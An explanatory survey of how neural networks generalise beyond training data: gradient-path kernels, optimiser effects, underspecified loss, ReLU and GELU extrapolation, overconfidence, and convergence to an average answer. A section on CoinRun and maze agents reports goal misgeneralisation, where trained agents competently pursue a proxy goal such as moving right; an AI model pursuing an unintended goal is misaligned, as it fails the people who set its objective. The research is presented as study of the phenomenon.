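where αₙ = −(1/N) ∫ ℓ′ₙ dt no longer depends on the query. Apart from the initial output, this is an ordinary kernel machine. For squared error its training can be solved exactly. The error splits into components, each with its own number λ that the kernel determines, and each component shrinks as e^(−λt), with λ scaled to suit the loss. Components with a large λ disappear quickly, and one with λ = 0 never shrinks at all.

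Researchers call training lazy when the similarity, or kernel, stays nearly fixed. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that for a network with one hidden layer, this fixed kernel is an average over randomly drawn hidden units. A simpler method, random features, freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that lazy training can use a richer kernel than random features because the hidden weights also have gradients, but that the features in lazy training are still fixed in advance.

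In feature learning, the similarity between inputs changes during training. This can happen even in a model with three weights, f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Suppose all three weights start at 0.1 and the model is trained on the input (1, 0) with label 2. The weight b₂ stays at 0.1, while a and b₁ rise together to about 1.41. The angle between the gradients at the training input and at the query (0, 5) grows from 60° to 87°, so by this measure the two inputs become almost unrelated.

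The output at (0, 5) still rises from 0.05 to 0.71, because it depends on a, which training changed. In the linear model, training on (1, 0) left the output at (0, 5) unchanged. Training a network with shared weights on some inputs can therefore also change its output on kinds of input that were not in the training data.

In real networks, training changes similarity to match the task. Guo and colleagues measured it for 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten from each class. Before training, the similarities were mixed across classes, but afterwards they were high within each class and close to zero between classes.

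Much of this change may come early in training. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) cites a finding by Fort and colleagues that the kernel can change rapidly at the start of training, after which a kernel method using the changed kernel approximates the network well. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that freezing the kernel of a fully trained network and using it to learn the task again as a kernel machine gave essentially the same error on new data. In these cases a kernel machine could reproduce the network's performance, but it needed a kernel taken from the network after some or all of its training.

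### Finite steps, mini-batches and Adam

The proof assumes infinitely small steps, each computed from the whole training set. In practice the steps are finite, each uses a random subset of the examples called a mini-batch, and the optimiser is often a variant of gradient descent such as Adam.

A finite step leaves an error because the gradient changes while the weights move. In the three-weight model, a step that changes both a and b₁ also changes the output by the product of the two changes, and the gradient at the start of the step does not include that product. Courtois, Morel and Arias showed in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) that the total error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. For linear regression, the error is zero. For a network trained with 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the sum is 1, so the bound alone does not guarantee a small error.

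Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed the error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. Within each step, they keep the gradients at the training examples fixed, as gradient descent does, and average the query's gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights. This gives an exact sum over steps and examples. For a small network that sorted data points into three classes, the sum matched the network's outputs to the computer's numerical precision when they averaged over 100 points along each step. For handwritten digits they used 200 points per step. With only one point per step, which amounts to the earlier approximation, the match was poor.

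This exact form has one kernel machine for every training step. Bell and colleagues could merge them into a single kernel machine only when the slope of the loss at each example stayed constant throughout training. The usual classification loss meets this condition if the model's outputs are treated as log-probabilities, because the loss is then minus the output for the correct class. Squared error does not meet it, because its slope shrinks as the fit improves. The proof also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so Bell and colleagues set the last layer's weights to zero before training.

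In March 2026 Guo and colleagues extended the identity to training with random mini-batches. In their version, the expected output is again the initial output plus a sum over training examples, where the expected output is the average over many runs that start from the same weights but draw different batches. If η is the step size and the total amount of training is held fixed, the remaining error is of order η for plain mini-batch training, for momentum and for RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps. For Adam, which combines momentum with such rescaling, the error is of order √η. At a step size of 0.001, √η is about 0.03, but the size of the error also depends on unknown constants in these bounds.

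The choice of optimiser changes the similarity. Momentum combines past gradients, giving older ones less weight, so the formula compares the query's current gradient with the examples' gradients at earlier times. RMSprop divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, which gives extra influence to weights with small gradients. In the example with input (2, 1) and label 15, this makes both weights move equally, so training from zero ends at (5, 5) instead of (6, 3). Both solutions fit the example exactly, but the prediction for the query (1, −2) is −5 with RMSprop and 0 with plain gradient descent. The minimum-norm result therefore holds for plain gradient descent but not for RMSprop, and two optimisers can produce models that make the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions on an input that the data don't constrain.

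The theorems assume that the model's output and loss are smooth functions of the weights. ReLU units have a kink at their threshold, so they meet this condition only in regions where no unit switches on or off. Training may cross the boundaries of these regions repeatedly, and Guo and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their image experiments use ReLU networks, so the results illustrate the theory but don't meet the conditions of the proof.

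*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, June 2026) derives the terms of order η for gradient descent, with and without mini-batches and momentum. One term gives more influence to directions in which the loss surface curves strongly. Mini-batches add another term, which depends on how the output curves as the weights change and is larger for smaller batches. Including these terms reduces the remaining error to order η².

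### What the kernel cannot correct

The March paper also describes the error left when training has settled. Guo and colleagues prove that, for squared error and ever smaller steps, this error ends up close to the kernel's null space. A pattern of error is in the null space if multiplying the error at each input by that input's similarity to a query, then averaging over the training distribution, gives zero for every query.

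Gradient descent can be checked by hand on the model ŷ = wx, trained on y = x² with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. If w starts at zero, an input of 0.5 pushes it up as much as an input of −0.5 pushes it down, so w stays at zero and all of x² remains as error.

The theorem concerns error averaged over the training distribution, so it gives no bound for an out-of-distribution query. Its proof also treats the loss as an average over the entire distribution rather than over a finite set of examples. The link to unfamiliar inputs is an analogy: if part of a query's gradient is perpendicular to the gradients of all the training examples, no training step corrects that part.

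Guo and colleagues tested this idea on images. They trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and mapped its gradients in two dimensions. The five trained digits formed separate clusters, while the digits 5 to 9 did not. As with the dogs and cats earlier, the network had not been trained to tell these digits apart.

They also tested a network trained on all ten handwritten digits on printed ones. It did relatively well on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. It tended to do better on printed digits whose gradients were more similar to those of the handwritten ones. The gradients for the letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to those for every digit. They interpret these results as evidence that networks mostly memorise and interpolate. The results are only suggestive, because there were about ten images per class, and a network that does relatively well on seven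 of ten digits in an unfamiliar style has carried over much of what it learned.

Gradients can also help flag unfamiliar inputs. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis building on the exact path kernel, argues that methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs already rely implicitly on breaking a prediction down in this way.

### Whether networks are "just" kernel machines

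Domingos draws strong conclusions from the identity. He says that kernel machines simply memorise the data and compare queries with it, and that a deep network's weights are a superposition of the training examples. He doubts that deep learning discovers new representations, because the architecture fixes the available features and gradient descent only selects among them. He also suggests that the identity helps explain why networks can fail quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example.

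The identity alone cannot support all of this, because it holds for every smooth model trained in small steps. It holds for a network that has memorised its examples and for one that has learned an exact rule for modular addition. It also holds for the one-weight model, which predicts correctly at x = 100.

The formula also differs from a standard kernel machine, whose coefficients and constant are the same for every query. Domingos notes that both depend on the query in this formula. The constant is the untrained model's output for the query, and each coefficient is an average weighted by similarity to the query. He offers an alternative in which the slopes of the loss go inside the kernel and every coefficient becomes −1. Bell and colleagues object that a similar construction does not produce a kernel because the resulting function is not symmetric, meaning that the similarity of x to x′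 differs from that of x′ to x.

A more important difference is that the similarity is learned. An ordinary kernel machine uses a measure of similarity that someone chose before training. The path kernel depends on the route the weights took during training, which depends on the data, so it exists only once training is over. In the three-weight model, a single example was enough to change the similarity. Domingos describes this as selecting features, and it can also be described as learning a representation. The examples determine what counts as similar as well as which labels the model combines.

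Finally, inputs can have similar gradients even when they are far apart, as Domingos illustrates with the peaks of a sine wave. For the model A sin(ωx), with weights A and ω, the gradient is (1, 0) at every peak, so all the peaks are equally similar in gradient regardless of the distance between them. Guo and colleagues trained a network on a square wave, which jumps between −1 and 1, and found that points on opposite sides of a jump were far apart in gradient despite being close as inputs.

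How much the two measures differ depends on the task. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to separate a circle of radius 1 from a disc of radius 0.5 inside it. The nearest training points by gradient were much the same as the nearest by ordinary distance. Guo and colleagues widened the disc to a radius of about 0.9, so that the classes almost touched. The nearest points by ordinary distance then came from both classes, while the nearest by gradient came increasingly from one class as training went on.

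The proposed explanation of why networks fail far from their training data relies on kernel values shrinking with distance. A path kernel's values need not shrink, which weakens the explanation. In a two-dimensional test by Bell and colleagues, the kernel values grew with distance from the training data in most directions, and the uncertainty estimated from them fell.

### The shape-connectivity experiment

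Courtois and colleagues tested whether gradient descent would find a simple, exact rule that a network could represent. They gave a network the outline of a closed shape and trained it to fill in the interior. In the idealised version of this task, a pixel is inside the shape if the number of outline pixels to its left in the same row is odd. This is the parity problem that local kernels fail on, applied to each row.

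Researchers trained a U-Net, a standard network for producing images, on 10,000 randomly generated shapes. They scored it by dividing the area shared by the true and predicted shapes by the total area the two cover together. It reached 99.80% and filled in some intricate shapes it had not seen, including one that might confuse a person. On a still more complex shape, the score fell to 51%. The researchers concluded that the network had not learned the rule and was comparing new shapes with known ones.

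The failure is good evidence that the network had not learned the exact rule, but weaker evidence for the kernel explanation. A network that had learned an approximate rule, adequate for moderately complex outlines, would also fail on this shape. The paper also reports a score for only one failed shape, the network was too large for its kernel to be computed, and it was trained with a more complicated optimiser than the paper's version of the identity covers.

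In their one-dimensional experiments, the input was a row of 128 zeros and ones, and the network had to fill in the row by the counting rule. They designed a network that could represent the rule exactly and trained it on 10,000 rows with ten ones each. If its layers had at least eight channels, it learned the rule and made almost no errors on rows with twenty ones. Two channels are enough to represent the rule, but with fewer than eight the network never learned it unless it started very close to the solution. Enlarging one of the network's filters also prevented it from learning the rule. A version with extra layers learned an approximate solution, whose error rose from about 0.001 on rows with ten ones to about 0.01 on rows with twenty.

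In the last experiment, each input was a row of 64 positions with exactly two ones, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. Two different rows are √2 apart if they share a one and 2 apart otherwise. Distance is therefore of little use here, because each row has many equally close neighbours with different labels. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on 1,024 examples with plain gradient descent, the method the identity describes. It then classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly, including at least 992 not in the training set. With more than two ones per row, plain gradient descent no longer achieved this accuracy outside the training set, but switching to Adam restored it.

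## What the training loss leaves open far from the data

In one of Courtois and colleagues' experiments, switching the optimiser changed how well a network classified rows outside its training set. Such differences can arise because the loss depends only on a model's outputs on the training inputs. Two models that agree on those inputs have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

The four points from the nearest-neighbour example, x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with labels y = x², show how large the difference can be. The function x² fits them exactly, and so does

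x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all four inputs. With c = 0.01, the two functions are never more than 0.01 apart between 0 and 3, but at x = 10 one returns 100 and the other 150.4. Other values of c give any output at x = 10 whatsoever. More examples between 0 and 3 would help only if their labels were precise enough to reveal a difference of 0.01.

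The output at x = 10 therefore depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. For example, if a linear model's weights start at zero, plain gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution.

### Language models with equal test loss

Testing a language model on new data from the same source does not remove the ambiguity, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*. They trained a transformer, the standard architecture for such models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the a's and b's are equal in number, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero under the training distribution, and neither the training loss nor the test loss depends on how a model continues it. A model could still satisfy the first rule by adding "bb".

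On eight-letter prompts of this kind, the trained model made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained model never did. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term, using helpful examples for one and harmful examples for the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their success rates on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely. This shows that models with equal loss can differ in this way, but not that ordinary training would produce such differences.

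Few prompts in real text have a probability of exactly zero, but rare ones have very little weight in the loss. Suppose one kind of prompt accounts for one training position in a billion, and two models differ only in the probability they give the correct next token there, 0.9 for one and 0.01 for the other. Their average losses differ by 10⁻⁹ × ln 90, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start from an idealised model that has this ability and construct another that lacks it but has an expected loss arbitrarily close to the original's. The two models' predictions differ only after certain long prompts, whose probability shrinks towards zero as they get longer.

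### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward rather than to match labels. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and moving right earned the same reward.

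When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. To test whether it was heading for the end wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right" as the better description of its behaviour. The network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore generalised differently from the same ambiguous training data.

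The agent still collects many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They then used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate goals from unrewarded test levels. They used one bit of human feedback to choose between the goals and trained the agent further on the chosen one, after which it got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

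The agent still acts competently when the coin is moved, even though this situation is out-of-distribution. It moves right, as is typical of the training levels, but it also times its jumps and avoids enemies in levels it has never seen, which it could not do by defaulting to a fixed action. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of capability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for the same distinction in later agents by scoring them on a proxy goal that training had never rewarded, and concluded that they could still pursue it.

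A few informative examples can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Training still included no coins in most of the level, but "move right" no longer earned the full reward. A small change is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent continued to rely on location until the area was quite large.

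### What decides between models with equal loss

Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line. When Langosco and colleagues tested it with a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so the preference for colour must come from the network and the way it learns.

Architecture and chance both affect how a model behaves far from its training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise valid strings of brackets. The valid training strings were correctly nested, and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All the models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of these kinds. The researchers then tested them on strings such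 as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested.

Most models followed one rule or the other quite consistently. One-layer models never learned nesting. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seeds that fixed the initial weights and data order. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, favoured nesting in two-layer models and counting in the others. A few one-layer models trained without weight decay classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong.

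Across many architectures, gradient descent also tends to favour some kinds of solution, including functions that vary slowly. In an experiment in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), a network trained on a sum of waves fitted the lower frequencies first, even when they had the smallest amplitudes. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives this order for shallow, very wide networks. In these networks, the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long.

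Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same preference for low frequencies in image classifiers. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that the strength of this preference depends heavily on the type of unit. The preference mainly affects how a network behaves between training examples. In the example with c = 0.01, both functions vary slowly between 0 and 3, so the preference hardly favours one over the other, although they differ by 50 at x = 10.

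A preference for simple features has clearer consequences for unfamiliar inputs. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. One class paired zeros with cars and the other paired ones with trucks, so either half of an image was enough to identify its class. The trained networks used only the digit. Swapping in photographs from the other class left their outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. They would confidently assign a zero joined to a truck to the class of zeros and cars.

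For their synthetic data, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using it. Networks relied on a one-piece feature even when it could classify only 95% of examples correctly and more complex features could classify them all. This preference can be avoided, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the joined images and reports a method, based on the leading components of a network's weights, for finding networks that also use the photographs.

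Gradient descent can also favour large margins, where the margin is the distance from the boundary between classes to the nearest training example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved this for linear classifiers trained with the usual classification loss on data that a straight boundary can separate. Once the classifier is right on every example, gradient descent can still reduce the loss by enlarging the weights. An example at distance m from the boundary then contributes roughly e^(−m|w|) to the loss, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. At |w| = 10, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 2. The nearest examples therefore dominate the gradient, and the boundary slowly turns away from them. *Position* (2026), a paper about how to organise machine learning research, describes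 an experiment by Lyu and Li in which the margins of networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10 kept growing after they had fitted every label.

These preferences can conflict. In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, the boundary with the largest margin uses all the features, but the networks learned a straight boundary with a small margin. Soudry and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it compares only linear classifiers.

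The optimiser can remove a preference altogether. Muon, a recent optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, makes each update equally strong in all the directions it changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version of Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on mini-batches. The network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. Both optimisers fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35.

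Simplicity does not always help, because learning the strongest feature first is an advantage only if that feature continues to predict the answer. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues marked each handwritten training digit with a pixel whose position revealed the label. On digits without the pixel, SGD did better than Muon if the pixel in training had been faint, and Muon did better if it had been bright.

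### Straight lines beyond the last example

In a ReLU network, the architecture alone determines much of how the output behaves far from the data. The output consists of linear pieces that meet where units switch on or off. A finite network has finitely many pieces, and the outermost ones extend to infinity.

A network with three hidden units can fit the four points with labels y = x²:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

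The network joins the points with line segments of slopes 1, 3 and 5. Continuing the last segment gives 9 + 5 × 7 = 44 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The nearest-neighbour and kernel rules were further off, returning at most 9. But the network's error grows without limit as x increases, and at x = 1,000 it returns 4,994 instead of 1,000,000.

Other ReLU networks fit the same points. Adding a fourth unit, c·max(0, x − 6), leaves all four training outputs unchanged and adds 4c at x = 10. With c = 14, the output there is 100, and with c = −11, it is 0. Training never changes c, as with the sixth unit in Guo and colleagues' small network.

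*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied how quickly the output approaches a straight line. Its theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error in the neural tangent kernel setting, with infinite width and infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. Experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths were consistent with this, as a straight line always explained more than 99% of the variation in the output along such a direction outside the training range.

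These networks therefore failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets outside the training range. They can succeed on linear targets. In the same setting, Xu and colleagues proved that if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. The condition matters because a ReLU network can bend at the origin. The function 2 max(0, x) + c·max(0, −x) fits the target 2x for every positive x, whatever the value of c, so positive examples alone do not determine the output for negative inputs.

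Changing a network's activation function changes how it extrapolates. Networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input extrapolated quadratic targets well, but deeper networks of the same units did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers of the input.

### High confidence far from the data

A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k and gives that class the probability e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the largest of these probabilities approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

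The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α. The network is linear on each of finitely many convex regions, so αx eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. For almost every x, one class has the largest v_k · x, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The theorem requires each class to have a different slope v_k in the region, which Hein and colleagues expect of normally trained networks.

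A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant. This only shifts the effect to larger α, because the lead still grows with α. Classifiers built from Gaussian kernels, by contrast, give each of K classes a probability of about 1/K far from the data.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues still found that networks could be highly confident about noise images, and that training them to be unsure about such images also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

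Agreement among several networks does not reliably show that their predictions far from the data are correct. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained a group of ReLU networks on 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and tested them at distances outside the training range. The networks' disagreement was only 9% of their error. The training loss did not determine their outputs at those distances, but the networks shared an architecture and a training method, and they extrapolated in the same direction.

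### Measurements on a parabola

Rocha and colleagues also measured how closely straight segments can follow a curve. If a segment of width h joins two points on a curve with second derivative f″, its largest error is h²f″/8. For y = x² and a width of 1, this is 0.25. For example, the segment from x = 2 to x = 3 gives 6.5 at x = 2.5, where the true value is 6.25. Lowering the segment by half its largest error gives the best possible fit, with an error of h²f″/16. Halving the width divides both errors by four, but no finite number of segments removes them.

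In 24 training runs on x², the networks' largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times the best possible for the number of pieces they used. In all but one run, the network did worse than straight segments joining points on the curve. So in many runs, the limit set by the architecture was not the main source of error.

More data helped even when the number of available pieces was fixed. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units to fit x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 to 150 examples cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better-placed breakpoints. Training on examples from this range placed no breakpoints outside it, where x² continues to curve.

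They then compared types of unit in networks with 64 hidden units, trained on the same range. The ReLU network continued roughly along the line 6x − 9 to the right of the data. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the output of the sigmoid network flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the largest training label of 9.

GELU, a smooth unit common in transformers, outputs xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A single unit approaches the line x on the right and zero on the left, so a GELU network might seem likely to grow on one side only. But a unit with a negative input weight is the mirror image, and adding the two gives

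GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1)

which approaches |x| on both sides. The trained network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, and its output diverged in both directions. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the truth is 40,000. Between −6 and 6 it was still the most accurate of the three, so a test just outside the training range would have given little warning.

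Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks with different widths and random seeds, and 14 of them diverged on both sides. The other network had only positive input weights, and its output returned to a constant on the left. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, because many other networks return to a constant far from their data.

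## Why network outputs often return to an average answer

As inputs move further from the training data, the outputs of many networks approach a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that this constant is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single answer that gives the lowest average training loss if the model ignores the input. That answer depends on the loss function and the training labels.

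### The best constant for each loss

For labels y₁, …, y_N and a loss ℓ, the optimal constant solution is the value c that minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

For squared error, the slope of this average with respect to c is −(2/N) Σ (yᵢ − c), which is zero when c is the mean label. The labels 0, 1, 4 and 9 from the parabola example have a mean of 3.5.

For absolute error, |yᵢ − c|, a small increase in c raises the error on every label below c and lowers it by the same amount on every label above. The average error is lowest when equally many labels lie on each side, so the best constant is the median. With the same four labels, any value from 1 to 4 gives the minimum average error of 3. If the largest label were 900 instead of 9, the mean would rise to 226.25, but the range of medians would stay the same.

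Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If class k makes up a fraction pₖ of the labels and the constant answer gives it probability qₖ, the average loss is

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

The first term on the right does not depend on the answer. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best constant answer matches the label frequencies. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, it gives each class a probability of 10%. If 95% of the labels in a collection of medical scans are "healthy", it gives "healthy" a probability of 95%, so an average answer can look confident.

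Some regression networks output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and train on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², leaving out constants. The best constant μ is again the mean of the labels, and the best constant σ² is their variance. For the labels 0, 1, 4 and 9, both μ and σ are 3.5. A network that fits these labels well gives a much narrower Gaussian at each training input, so its predicted uncertainty would grow if its output returned to the constant answer.

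### How gradient descent stores the constant

A linear model with a bias, f(x) = w · x + b, shows how training can put the average answer into the weights. Suppose w and b start at zero, and the n training inputs are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The bias acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so gradient descent on squared error ends at the minimum-norm fit, where w = Σ αᵢxᵢ and b = Σ αᵢ with the same coefficients αᵢ.

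Because the inputs are at right angles, the output at xᵢ is αᵢ + b, and an exact fit requires αᵢ = yᵢ − b. Adding this up over all the examples gives b = Σ yᵢ − nb, so

b = Σ yᵢ / (n + 1)

If a query is at right angles to every training input, w · x = 0 and the model returns its bias, b. With 99 examples and a mean label of 10, b is 990/100 = 9.9. This is 0.1 below the mean because the bias starts at zero, and that starting value counts as one extra label in the average. If the bias started at 10, it would end at exactly 10.

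The kernel, which measures the gradient similarity of two inputs, is x · x′ + 1, where the 1 comes from the bias. The query has a similarity of 1 to every example, so all the examples count equally. Guo and colleagues say that out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs receive weak or ambiguous corrections from the training examples. A final bias is an exception because its gradient is 1 at every input, so each correction to it applies in full to every query.

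A query that partly resembles one example gets an output between that example's label and 9.9, the output for a query that resembles none of the examples. If one of the 99 labels is 30, and a query of length 1 has an overlap (dot product) of 0.5 with that example and none with the others, the output is 9.9 + 0.5 × (30 − 9.9) = 19.95. As the overlap falls from 1 to 0, the output falls from 30 to 9.9.

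The longer the inputs, the smaller the share of the average label that ends up in the bias. For inputs of length r, the bias is Σ yᵢ / (n + r²). With r = 10 it is 4.97, half the mean label. Longer inputs let the other weights fit the labels with smaller changes, so the bias contributes less to the fit.

The model also learns the constant first. As in the kernel analysis of training, each component of the error shrinks as e^(−λt). Here λ is n + 1 = 100 for the part that all examples share and 1 for every other part. By the time the shared part has fallen below 1% of its initial size, the other parts are still at 95% of theirs, so the model gives nearly the same answer to every training input.

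In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that linear networks with several layers learn in the same order if the data have a certain symmetry. They also saw this order in image networks, and in people who spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets.

Image networks without biases also started near the constant. They stopped doing so when the researchers moved each class of handwritten digit to its own part of a larger picture, so that images of different classes did not overlap. Features that all the inputs share can therefore act as a bias. But in the linear theory, a constant learned this way contributes in proportion to the query's overlap with the average training input, so it would contribute nothing for a query that lacks the shared features.

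### The trend across eight datasets

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that predictions on high-dimensional inputs approach the optimal constant solution as the inputs move further from the training distribution. They tested this with networks trained on eight datasets.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Artistic renditions and sketches |
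| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS, 17 classes of living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS, 26 classes of objects | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin lesion images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits, labelled with age | Blurred portraits |

The image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. The text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Some models were trained to classify inputs with cross-entropy, some to predict rewards with squared error, and those with continuous labels were trained with a Gaussian likelihood.

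To measure how OOD a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. For images, this classifier was linear and used representations from a separate network trained on ImageNet. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test inputs coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far the model's predictions were from the optimal constant solution, using KL divergence for probabilities and mean squared error for rewards.

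As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant. This trend was fairly consistent across the losses, architectures, and image and text data.

One possible explanation is that networks produce smaller outputs on unfamiliar inputs. In a classifier with balanced classes, this would look the same as a return to the optimal constant solution, because small scores give nearly equal probabilities. Models trained on the Gaussian likelihood make it possible to distinguish the two explanations, because they also predict a variance. When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten sixes or added noise to photographs of cars, the predicted variance rose towards the variance of the training labels.

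Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both measurements have limits. The OOD score measures how easy a test set is to recognise, which can differ from how hard it is to predict. A test set containing only training-type images that share one feature would score high, even though the model might handle it well. The distance to the constant can be compared between test sets only if their labels have similar distributions.

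The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Models tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong, wherever those inputs come from, so this selection alone would bring the predictions closer to the constant.

### Why representations shrink

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming representation φ by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Kang and colleagues propose that the weights produce a weak response to the representation of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, so Wφ is small and the result depends more on b. The effect compounds over layers. For example, if each layer halved the size of an OOD input's representation relative to a familiar input's, four layers would reduce it to a sixteenth.

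The way gradient descent trains W suggests why W would respond weakly. In a linear model, each update to the weights is a combination of the training inputs. Similarly, each update to W is a combination of the representations that the training examples produce at that layer. If the initial weights are small, or weight decay has shrunk them, W therefore produces little output for a representation orthogonal to all of the training representations.

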